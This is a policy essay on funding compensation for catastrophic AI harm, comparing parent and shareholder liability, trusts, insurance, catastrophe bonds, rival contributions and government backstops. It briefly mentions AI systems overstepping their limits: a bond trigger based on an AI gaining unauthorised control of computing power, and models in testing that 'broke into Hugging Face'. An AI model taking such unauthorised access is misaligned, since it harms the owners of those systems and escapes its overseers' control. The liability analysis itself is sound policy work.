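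A parent can also be liable for its own conduct, without any veil piercing. The leading case, *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), concerned the American Superfund law, which makes the operators of polluted sites pay to clean them up. Hopkins (1999), in *United States v. Bestfoods*, explains that federal appeals courts had disagreed about when a parent was liable. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, a parent is liable if a court pierces the veil or if the parent itself managed operations related to pollution, according to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*. Taking an active part in the subsidiary's general affairs is not enough. Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin* notes that the Court asked whether the parent ran the polluting plant, not just the company that owned it.

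A court that applied this approach to AI would ask who ran the training, testing and release of the model. If SpaceX engineers with no job at xAI decided that a Grok model was safe to release, SpaceX could be liable for that decision. If SpaceX only chose xAI's directors and approved its budget, it probably would not be liable. Decisions by executives who work for both companies would be harder to attribute to SpaceX, because under *Bestfoods* courts presume that such executives act for the subsidiary when they deal with its business.

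Some state courts go a little further. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), the families of two workers killed in a refinery fire blamed budget cuts that the parent company had imposed. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a parent can be liable if it directs a budget strategy in disregard of the subsidiary's interests and could foresee the injury. An AI company that ordered its subsidiary to cut safety testing could face a similar claim.

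All these rules discourage a parent from letting its own safety staff intervene in the subsidiary's work, because the more they intervene, the more likely the parent is to be liable if something goes wrong. Lawyers may therefore advise a parent with a good safety team to keep that team away from the subsidiary's models.

Someone who buys a company's assets does not usually take on its debts. The main exceptions, known as successor liability, apply when the buyer agreed to take on the debts, the sale amounts to a merger, the buyer merely continues the seller under another name, or the sale is fraudulent. California's Supreme Court added another exception in *Ray v. Alad* (1977). It let a man who had fallen from a ladder sue the company that had bought the ladder maker's business and kept making the same ladders, because the original maker had dissolved.

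If California courts treated a model as a product, a company that bought a failed developer's models and kept selling them under the same name might be liable for earlier injuries. But bankruptcy courts can approve sales "free and clear" of many old claims, and a failed developer would probably sell its models that way. It is hard to say how far the court's order would bind people who have not yet been injured, as it is with future claims in bankruptcy generally.

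### The ARCH Act's definition of a developer

Legislators could avoid much of this litigation by defining the developer more broadly. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, wrote a model bill for American states called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. A company that controls a developer, or shares a controller with one, also counts as a developer if that control is day-to-day managerial authority over developing, training, testing or releasing AI models. Passive investors, lenders and individual board members without that authority do not count.

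Under this definition, a parent that manages its subsidiary's AI work gains nothing by keeping the subsidiary short of assets, because victims could claim against the parent without proving fraud or mixed accounts. The bill also makes everyone in a model's "chain of development" liable for the whole loss, so a developer could not escape liability by letting an independent start-up fine-tune and release its model.

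The definition still leaves two gaps. A parent could own all of a subsidiary's shares, take all its profits and avoid liability by leaving AI decisions to the subsidiary's managers. The definition may also not cover a sister company that owns cash or patents but makes no decisions about models, so a group could put its money there. Adding every company in which the developer's parent holds a majority would close both gaps, but it would also expose businesses unrelated to AI to liability.

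Another clause could hurt the people the bill is meant to help. It voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a developer for liability under the Act. The Future of Life Institute seems to have wanted to protect customers, since it complains in the bill that developers use contracts to pass liability to customers. Taken literally, though, the clause would also void a liability insurance policy, or a passive parent's promise to pay its subsidiary's damages. The bill does not require developers to hold insurance or a reserve, so it adds defendants without ensuring that any of them can pay.

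### How companies behave when owners are protected

*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) studied whether companies avoid damages by moving dangerous work into small firms. Ringleb and Wiggins expected this to happen most with hazards like asbestos, where the damages are very large and workers fall ill long after exposure. The delay gives a small firm time to earn its profits and close. They ran regressions on the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability rules became stricter. In a later summary, they link the stricter rules to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors.

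This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Counting new small firms does not show that large companies created them to avoid damages, and other things changed in those industries too. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a later study of state laws that made polluters strictly liable, found less support for the idea. Its regressions suggest that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but that their number did not necessarily grow. It also found that strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of toxic releases overall.

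*Bestfoods* made a stronger test possible because it changed the law in only part of the country. Before 1998, some federal appeals courts held parents liable if they controlled a subsidiary or had the ability to control it, while others already used a narrow standard. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants in regions where parents gained protection with plants in regions where little changed. The data covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each.

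Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic pollution into the ground than the comparison plants. They also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Akey and Appel found no significant change in output or employment, so the extra pollution did not come from making more goods. The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were already less able to pay their debts, which makes sense because a parent's protection matters only if the subsidiary cannot pay. Parents with a lot to gain from the decision rose in value by about 1% around the time of the Supreme Court hearing.

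This is good evidence that protecting parents makes their subsidiaries less careful. The comparison was between plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals, so a difference between careful and careless corporate groups is unlikely to explain the result. The size of the effect may not carry over to AI. Superfund clean-ups cost $43 million on average, which many subsidiaries could pay themselves. An AI subsidiary that might do a thousand times more harm than it could pay for would have a much weaker incentive to be careful, although its parent might still worry about regulators and its reputation.

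### Good reasons for subsidiaries

Companies set up most subsidiaries for reasons other than to avoid paying victims. Akey and Appel cite a count of more than 200,000 subsidiaries among 17,731 listed companies in 52 countries. Companies use them to run joint ventures, borrow against a single project, satisfy foreign regulators and reduce tax. A company may also want to keep a business it has just bought separate, because the buyer cannot know everything that business has done.

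Separation can even help some victims. If debris from a SpaceX rocket destroys someone's house, the owner does not have to share SpaceX's assets with everyone injured by Grok. Starlink's suppliers can also offer credit without assessing the risks of chatbots. Banning AI subsidiaries would lose these benefits, so it makes more sense to change what the parent owes.

Muchlinski (2010), in *Limited liability and multinational enterprises*, argues that a corporate group should bear the risks it now passes to involuntary creditors by using separate companies to shield its controller. A simple version of this rule would make parents liable for injury claims their subsidiaries could not pay. The usual reasons for limited liability are weak here because, as Akey and Appel note, benefits such as not having to monitor the company matter much more to small investors than to a parent that already runs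 its subsidiary.

Parent liability would let the victims in the first example reach $100 billion again, instead of the thin subsidiary's $1 billion, but it would not provide any of the other $900 billion. It might also encourage developers to license their models to small independent companies instead of using subsidiaries, the kind of avoidance that Ringleb and Wiggins studied. Legislators would need something like the ARCH Act's chain of development to prevent that.

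### Making shareholders pay for injuries

Hansmann and Kraakman went further in 1991 and proposed ending limited liability for torts, even in publicly traded companies. Each shareholder would owe a share of the unpaid damages in proportion to her holding. If a disaster left $900 billion unpaid, the owner of 1% of the company would owe $9 billion. Shareholders would not have to cover for others who could not pay, so they would not need to check one another's wealth.

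Even under unlimited liability, a small investor would owe a limited amount in practice. At November's offering price, $1,100 of Anthropic shares was about a billionth of the company. If Anthropic left $900 billion of damages unpaid, an investor with that stake would lose the $1,100 and owe another $900, a serious loss but nowhere near ruin. Pension funds and other large investors would owe far more, so they would have a reason to ask about safety before buying.

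Shareholders would try to sell as soon as a disaster looked likely. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore hold liable the people who owned shares when victims filed their claims, when managers first realised that claims were very likely, or when the company dissolved without a successor, whichever came first. Including the managers' knowledge stops insiders from escaping liability by selling before the first lawsuit, but it also gives managers a reason not to investigate.

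Critics doubted that victims could collect from shareholders. The law professor Joseph Grundfest argued in 1992 that shares in dangerous companies would end up with investors beyond the courts' reach, such as foreigners and thinly funded investment vehicles. Janet Cooper Alexander, another law professor, pointed out that a state court may have no power over shareholders who live elsewhere and whose only connection to the state is their shares in the company. Both objections apply to AI developers, whose investors include foreign state funds. A federal statute could solve some problems with American shareholders, but it would do little about money held abroad.

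Collecting even part of what shareholders owed could matter in a catastrophe. If victims recovered only a third of it, they would receive $300 billion on top of the developer's $100 billion. Parent liability and veil piercing cannot raise that much, because they give victims access only to money that the group already has. However, shareholder liability would raise the cost of capital for every developer, including careful ones, since investors would want a higher return for taking on the risk.

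## Ways to secure money before anyone claims

Under Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal, victims would have to pursue thousands of shareholders after a disaster. Legislators could instead make a developer set money aside, or buy someone else's promise to pay, while it is still financially healthy. The main designs differ in who provides the money and whether the developer's other creditors can take it before victims do.

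| Design | Who holds the money | Who can reach it | What triggers payment | If the developer fails or sells the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | An independent trustee | Only the claimants named in the trust | A judgment, a settlement or the trustee's decision | The money stays in the trust |
| Captive insurer | An insurance company that the developer owns | People with claims under the policy | A valid claim under the policy | The money may be gone if the captive lent it to the developer |
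| Surety bond | A surety company | The agency or trustee named in the bond | The developer's failure to pay | The surety must still pay, but can usually cancel future cover |
| Mutual insurer | An insurer that several developers own | People with claims against any member | A valid claim under the policy | The money survives one member's failure, but perhaps not several |
| Catastrophe bond | A separate company that holds investors' cash | Whoever the contract names | An event defined in the contract | The cash stays until the bond matures, often after three years |
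| Payments from all firms after an accident | Each firm keeps its own | Victims left unpaid | Damage above a set amount | Payment depends on the other firms' solvency |
| State backstop | The taxpayer | Whoever the legislature names | An official declaration | The developer's failure makes no difference |

A trust works because money that a company has put in a genuine trust for other people generally stays out of its bankruptcy. A state law that only gave people harmed by AI the right to be paid first probably would not work, since federal law sets the order of payment in bankruptcy. A state would have to require the developer to put the money in trust in advance, whereas Congress could change the order of payment.

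A captive insurer secures money less well than a trust because the developer controls it. Captives often lend their money back to the parent company, and that loan is worth very little if the developer goes bankrupt.

A surety bond resembles insurance, except that a surety that pays can demand the money back from the developer. Sureties therefore prefer customers who can repay them, and they ask for collateral when they doubt that a customer can. If the developer has to post $50 billion of collateral for a $50 billion bond, the bond adds no new money.

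### What a first claim on $50 billion is worth

Suppose the developer with $100 billion causes the $1,000 billion disaster and owes $400 billion under contracts. If all creditors rank equally, each collects about seven cents on the dollar. The victims get about $71 billion and the contract creditors get about $29 billion.

Now suppose $50 billion of the $100 billion is in a trust for victims. The victims take all of it and are still owed $950 billion. If they can still claim that balance, they compete with the $400 billion of contract claims for the other $50 billion and get about $35 billion of it, for a total of about $85 billion.

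| What victims collect | $1,000 billion of harm | $100 billion of harm |
|---|---|---|
| No trust, all creditors rank equally | $71 billion | $20 billion |
| $50 billion trust, victims can claim the balance | $85 billion | $56 billion |
| $50 billion trust, victims give up the balance | $50 billion | $50 billion |

A trust that made victims give up their other claims would leave them $21 billion worse off after the larger disaster than having no trust. Legislators might be tempted to include such a clause because companies that pay into compensation funds usually want the lawsuits to end in return.

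The trust helps victims of the smaller disaster most, nearly tripling what they recover. If lenders and suppliers have security over everything else the developer owns, the trust would raise the victims' recovery from nothing to $50 billion.

The contract creditors lose what the victims gain, about $14 billion in the larger disaster. A 1% chance of that loss costs them $140 million on average, so they should not need to charge the developer much more. Keeping the money in a trust costs far more, about $5.5 billion a year if the trust earns 4% and the business would have earned 15%.

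Congress could get the victims the same $85 billion without locking up any money by giving them first claim on the first $50 billion of the developer's assets. That works only while the developer still has its $100 billion. If it has spent all but $30 billion, first priority gets the victims $30 billion, whereas a trust would have kept $50 billion for them. Whether locking up money is worth the cost therefore depends on how likely the developer is to spend it, and developers with large computing contracts are very likely to spend it.

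### Reactors, rockets and coal mines

The United States has required reactor owners to secure money for nuclear accidents since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the country's reactors, each reactor site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, whoever caused it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total from both sources at $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge. The industry's liability is capped at that total, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

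The scheme costs its members little in a normal year. In 2025 the average site paid about $1.5 million, or 0.3%, for its $500 million of insurance, and the owners keep the other $15 billion until an accident happens. The scheme can also pay quickly. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, around half of the private cover then available.

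The cap on liability makes the Act a poor model for a very large AI disaster. If Congress copied it with the same figures, victims of the $1,000 billion disaster would get $16 billion from the whole industry, less than the $71 billion they would get from the bankruptcy of the one developer responsible, even after sharing with its contract creditors. The Act's layers are worth copying without the cap, or with a much higher one.

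Reactor owners also save money to dismantle their plants. Kock (2026), in *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding*, reports that at the end of 2024, trusts for 94 operating reactors held about $84 billion and trusts for 23 reactors that had shut down held $11.5 billion. Owners recalculate the required minimum every year and report to the NRC every two years, or every year when a reactor is close to shutting down. They must correct any reported shortfall by the time the next report is due. The 2025 review found no shortfalls.

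Nuclear decommissioning trusts can fill slowly because most of the spending is decades away. Vogtle 4, a reactor in Georgia, can run until 2063. Its trust held $24 million, compared with a minimum of $549 million, according to the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees*. An AI model might cause its worst damage in its first month, when a trust filling that slowly would be almost empty.

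Another weakness is that the trusts depend on share prices. The investment consultant Callan found that their funding rose from 82.5% of estimated costs in 2022 to almost 100% in 2024, mostly because share prices went up. An AI disaster would probably bring down the market just as victims needed the money, so a trust for AI victims should hold short-term government debt, even though it earns less.

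Federal space launch law offers one way to decide how much money to secure against improbable accidents. A launch company must have insurance or money of its own to cover the "maximum probable loss" to outsiders, which the Federal Aviation Administration calculates as the largest loss with at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening. The statute limits this requirement to $500 million. It also provides for the federal government to pay claims above the private cover, but only if Congress later votes to provide the money.

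The AI disaster in the running example has a 1% chance of happening, which is 100,000 times the launch threshold. Under the same test, all $1,000 billion would count, and only a statutory limit would make the requirement affordable. Legislators who used this approach would not have to argue about whether a 1% disaster is "likely", but they would still need an estimate of the loss. Engineers can model where a rocket's debris will fall, but nobody has a comparable model of what a misused AI system would do.

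Coal mining shows the danger of accepting a company's own promise to pay. Since 1977 American mining companies have had to provide security for restoring the land, but regulators could let financially strong companies "self-bond", which meant promising to pay without outside backing. Alpha, Arch and Peabody, three of the largest producers, together held more than $2 billion of self-bonds when they went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. During the bankruptcy, Wyoming accepted a $61 million priority claim in place of Alpha's $411 million self-bond. Arch and Peabody replaced their self-bonds with outside security when they left bankruptcy, so taxpayers avoided the worst outcome.

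A rule for AI should not let rich developers self-bond for catastrophes. A developer with $100 billion would easily pass a test of financial strength today, but the disaster that created the claims would also destroy the finances that had justified letting it self-bond.

### What bonding did to Texas oil companies

Texas provides the best evidence on how a security requirement changes companies' behaviour. Oil and gas companies there must plug wells that have stopped producing, but small operators often went bankrupt first and left the state with the cost. A law passed in 2001 required every operator to post a bond or other security. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) describes this security as private insurance, with premiums based on an operator's finances and safety record.

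*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) measures the rule's effects using its staggered introduction in Texas. Each operator had to comply when its annual licence came up for renewal between March 2002 and February 2003. Operators could not choose when to comply because the regulator had assigned the renewal months long before. The paper could therefore compare the output of operators that already had bonds with that of operators that did not yet need them in the same month.

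Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* reports that about 15% of operators left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 9% the year before. Among the smallest fifth of operators, the share that left rose from 17% to 28%, while among the largest fifth it stayed at 7%. Output fell by about 5% among the smallest four-fifths of operators. Much of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

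Environmental results improved a lot. Companies that left the industry before the rule abandoned about 8 unplugged wells for every 100 leases they had operated, compared with 2.5 for companies that left afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%, and the American Economic Association notes that the improvement came from small drillers. Well blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana to account for wider changes in the industry. The figures for abandoned wells and violations are stronger evidence, because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies.

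The Texas rule worked partly by driving out the operators with the worst records, as Shavell's model of minimum asset requirements predicts. It probably would not work as well for frontier AI. Texas had thousands of operators with years of inspection records, so bond sellers could tell good risks from bad ones. They would have far less information about a handful of AI developers, none of which has caused a catastrophe. They might refuse small developers because of their size, even if those developers' models are safer.

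Bonding did not fully solve the problem either. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that nearly 8,900 Texas wells still have no solvent owner. GAO, the federal government's audit office, found that 84% of the bonds it could link to wells on federal land were probably too small to pay for cleaning up all the wells they covered.

Companies can also sell their wells to a buyer less able to pay. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman) covers hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. About 8% change operator in a typical year, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Five years after a transfer, wells that no longer produce are 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar wells that stayed with their operator. The gap is larger when the buyer is small. Some of these sales make economic sense,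 because small companies can keep a poor well running more cheaply, but the public bears the risk that they will not plug it.

### An insurer that developers own together

Trout would make insurance compulsory only for the few developers at the frontier. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or the use of AI to build biological weapons, and insurers could not exclude those events. Trout argues that a broader requirement with limits of around $100 million would do much less for safety, because insurers would sell small policies and use losses to work out what to charge, which does not work for a disaster that must never happen.

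Developers could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, which insures only its owner. A captive would probably accept its owner's view of the risk, so it would do little to correct overconfidence. If regulators allowed captives, the richest developers would use them, and smaller competitors would find no insurer selling the cover they need.

Ordinary insurers would be unlikely to sell $2 billion of cover. Those Trout spoke to might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, 20 to 33 times the rate nuclear sites pay. Trout expects the market to fail above about $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, it could require insurers to provide the cover together through a joint underwriting association, which would probably charge more than a mutual.

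Even at an annual premium of 6% to 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. That is at most 0.25% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2026, but 12% to 20% of the assets of a start-up that has $1 billion. Trout suggests that smaller developers could buy less cover if they do less.

A mutual would also tie up less capital than separate reserves. Five developers that each kept $2 billion in reserve would tie up $10 billion. If they were confident that only one would have a disaster at a time, a mutual could hold $2 billion, or $400 million from each. But several might have disasters at once, because developers use similar methods and an attack that works on one model often works on others.

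It is unclear whether a mutual could set sensible prices. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that by the 1970s nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. This proved roughly right, whereas a government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. But a reactor stays much the same for decades, while a developer may replace its best model within months. Trout accepts that this is a serious difficulty. Premiums based only on a developer's size would still rise as it released models more widely, but they would not reward it for being careful.

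Insurance can make its customers careless, since someone else pays for their accidents. A mutual's members would pay for one another's accidents, so they would have a reason to inspect one another, and nuclear insurers employ engineers to inspect plants. The incentive is weaker if developers are liable only for negligence. Courts often judge negligence by what the rest of the industry does, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can save money by keeping its standards low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability. A mutual run by the developers would have even more reason to resist a higher standard, because its owners would also pay for the extra precautions.

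Cover of $2 billion would pay for almost none of the $1,000 billion disaster, so the main justification for the proposal has to be that inspections would prevent accidents.

### Selling the risk to investors

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes similar bonds for AI. Investors would put cash into a separate company, which would keep it in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly fee. If a defined AI catastrophe happened, the cash would go towards the damages and the investors would lose it. Otherwise they would get it back when the bond ended.

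Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want an extra return of four to six times that loss, because the risk is new and hard to measure. The developer would then pay 10% to 14% of the cover each year. If five developers each spent $10 million, together they could buy about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

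A $50 billion bond would cost $5 billion to $7 billion a year at those rates, about the same as the $5.5 billion a developer gives up by locking $50 billion in a trust. If the chance of losing the money were 1% a year instead of 2%, the bond would cost $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year by the same formula. The bond would be better for victims than the trust, because it brings in outside money and leaves the developer with its own $100 billion. Victims of the $1,000 billion disaster would get $50 billion from the bond and about $70 billion from the bankruptcy, or about $120 billion in total. If the contract paid the developer instead of the victims, the developer's other creditors would share the money and the victims would get only $107 billion.

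Finding investors for a $50 billion bond would be very difficult. In mid-2025 all the world's catastrophe bonds totaled little more than that. Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because a hurricane rarely affects the stock market, but an AI catastrophe probably would, so their other investments might lose value at the same time. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could bet against technology shares to protect themselves.

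How useful the bond is to victims depends on what triggers payment. If investors lose their money only when a court awards damages, payment will be accurate but could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a set amount of computing power, would allow faster payment, but it might occur without hurting anyone, or a disaster might happen in some other way. A trigger based on industry-wide losses would avoid arguments about which model was responsible but weaken each developer's reason to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, so that a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court decides who gets it.

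To reduce moral hazard, they would charge higher fees to developers with worse safety records, as measured by an independent index. No such index exists yet, and a developer could learn to score well on it without becoming safer. It would be simpler to make the developer pay the first part of any damages itself. Otherwise, a $50 billion bond would cover the whole cost of a $50 billion accident, and the developer would lose little beyond paying higher fees later.

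Smaller developers would struggle to use these bonds on their own, because each bond needs lawyers, audits and a risk model, however little it covers. A shared bond would spread those costs but make it harder to charge each developer for its own risk.

### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a frontier developer cannot pay everything it owes for harm it caused, the other frontier developers pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated from measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. The proposal is based on state guaranty funds, which use money from surviving insurers to pay policyholders when an insurer fails.

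The proposal locks up no capital and needs no insurer to set a price in advance. It also gives developers a reason to share safety tools and watch one another. If necessary, Friedman would add an antitrust exemption so that developers could agree on safety standards.

However, the amounts could be enormous. Suppose six developers each have $100 billion and no other debts, and one of them causes the $1,000 billion disaster. The victims collect $100 billion from the developer responsible and up to $500 billion from the other five, and all six go bankrupt. If the law limited the contribution of each of the other five to $10 billion, the victims would get $150 billion in total and those five would survive.

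Without a limit, a careful developer would face more risk from its rivals than from its own models. If each of the six independently had a 1% chance of causing the disaster, a developer would face about a 5% chance of being ruined by one of the other five. That gives it a strong reason to monitor them, but rivals guard their secrets, and it may be unable to find out what it is being asked to pay for. The risk is also a strong reason to stay out of the industry or move abroad.

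Small developers would owe small shares under a formula based on computing power or revenue, though investors might avoid a start-up with a debt of unknown size. A start-up might also be unable to pay its share, leaving richer developers to pay more. Because nobody has to save in advance, developers might no longer have the money when their contributions are due. Price-Anderson has the same weakness, but its contributions are at most about $166 million per reactor, and many separate companies own the reactors. The few frontier AI developers depend on the same investors and suppliers, so an accident at one could leave the others short of money too.

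In Friedman's simplest version, rivals pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money, to limit moral hazard. Friedman also considers an earlier trigger, because bankruptcy could destroy a company that was about to make a safety breakthrough. This exception would be hard to apply, since any developer facing bankruptcy could say that its safety research was too valuable to lose. Legislators who did use an earlier trigger could at least make the rivals' payments loans, as Friedman suggests, so that the responsible developer would still owe the money.

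### A government promise held in preparation

In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop but introduce it in stages. The first stage would be to collect data on AI incidents, because Congress cannot set a sensible level for the backstop without knowing what kinds of losses occur. Private money would cover losses first, then an industry fund, then the government.

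CSIS's illustrative figures are about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. They come from a July 2026 report by AI insurers, brokers and researchers, including some at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the same report describes a severe AI event that causes around $100 billion of direct losses. A $30 billion pool would cover about 30% of those losses, and 3% of the $1,000 billion disaster. The government would have to pay most of the rest, or the victims would go uncompensated.

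The Price-Anderson Act commits Congress only to consider whether to provide help beyond the private layers, although CSIS describes the federal government as standing behind them. An AI backstop on the same terms would leave victims unsure of payment, whereas a guaranteed sum would entitle them to it and oblige taxpayers to fund it. Legislators should decide which they intend before they describe the money as secured.

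A backstop doesn't require developers to lock up capital, so it would be the easiest design for small developers to afford. It also has the worst moral hazard, because developers and their insurers have less reason to be careful if they expect the government to pay. CSIS would reduce this by making the private layers pay first. Trout is more critical of compensation funds that charge an industry a flat fee, such as the American fund for oil spills, and thinks they are reasonable only alongside strict safety rules. The government could charge developers for the backstop according to their risk, but it would have as much trouble setting prices as an insurer does.

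The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe in advance. CSIS points to the drug company Merck, which lost about $1.4 billion in the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. Its insurers refused to pay, calling the attack an act of war, and the parties settled only in January 2024. CSIS wants the law to state what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and which official decides. A definition limited to model failures could leave out a disaster in which the model worked as designed and a criminal used it to attack a power grid.

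### Choices that a reserve rule has to make

These designs can be combined. A developer might keep a trust for ordinary claims, buy outside cover for larger ones, and owe a limited contribution when a rival fails. Whatever the combination, the rule's drafters have to settle six matters.

**Trigger.** The rule needs one event that starts the duty to hold money and another that lets victims receive it. To cover the 1% disaster, the duty could begin when a developer trains a model above a set level of ability. Release would be too late, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. A court judgment is the safest trigger for payment, but the trustee should be able to advance money for urgent needs, as the insurers did after Three Mile Island.

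**Amount.** Latent injuries and catastrophes need separate calculations. An actuary can estimate unreported injury claims from test results and past cases, but legislators would have to choose a fixed sum or a formula for the money set aside for catastrophes. A new developer could pay into its trust over several years if insurance covered the shortfall from the first day.

The NRC's two-year review cycle is too slow for companies that release several models a year. An outside reviewer with access to the developer's test results and records could check whether enough money is set aside every year, before each major release and after any serious incident. A developer that had set aside too little would have perhaps 90 days to add money. Until it did, it could not pay dividends, buy back shares or lend money to other companies in its group.

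**Release.** The developer should get unused money back once the time limits for claims have passed. Someone independent has to approve each withdrawal, because a developer that needs cash for chips will always have a reason to say the reserve is too large. Even in the well-established nuclear system, a review published by the NRC Office of the Inspector General in 2025 recommended closer monitoring of how owners use their trusts.

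**Priority.** Only people with injury claims should be able to reach the money, and they should keep their right to claim any unpaid balance from the developer. The trust's rules also have to stop the earliest claimants from taking everything. Under Price-Anderson, once payments would exceed 15% of the available funds, a federal court must approve a plan for distributing the rest. For a $50 billion trust, that threshold would be $7.5 billion.

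**Limits on transfers.** The regulator should calculate the reserve for the whole corporate group, not for each company. Before selling a model, the developer should have to show that the buyer has its own reserve, and it should remain liable for harm that occurred before the sale if the buyer cannot pay. Offshore oil already has a version of this rule. Oil & Gas Journal's *When wells go idle* reports that regulators called on previous owners to pay for the clean-up after the producers Fieldwood and Cox went bankrupt. If a developer lets the public download a model, no buyer takes over the duty, so the developer would have to keep the reserve for as long as people could bring claims.
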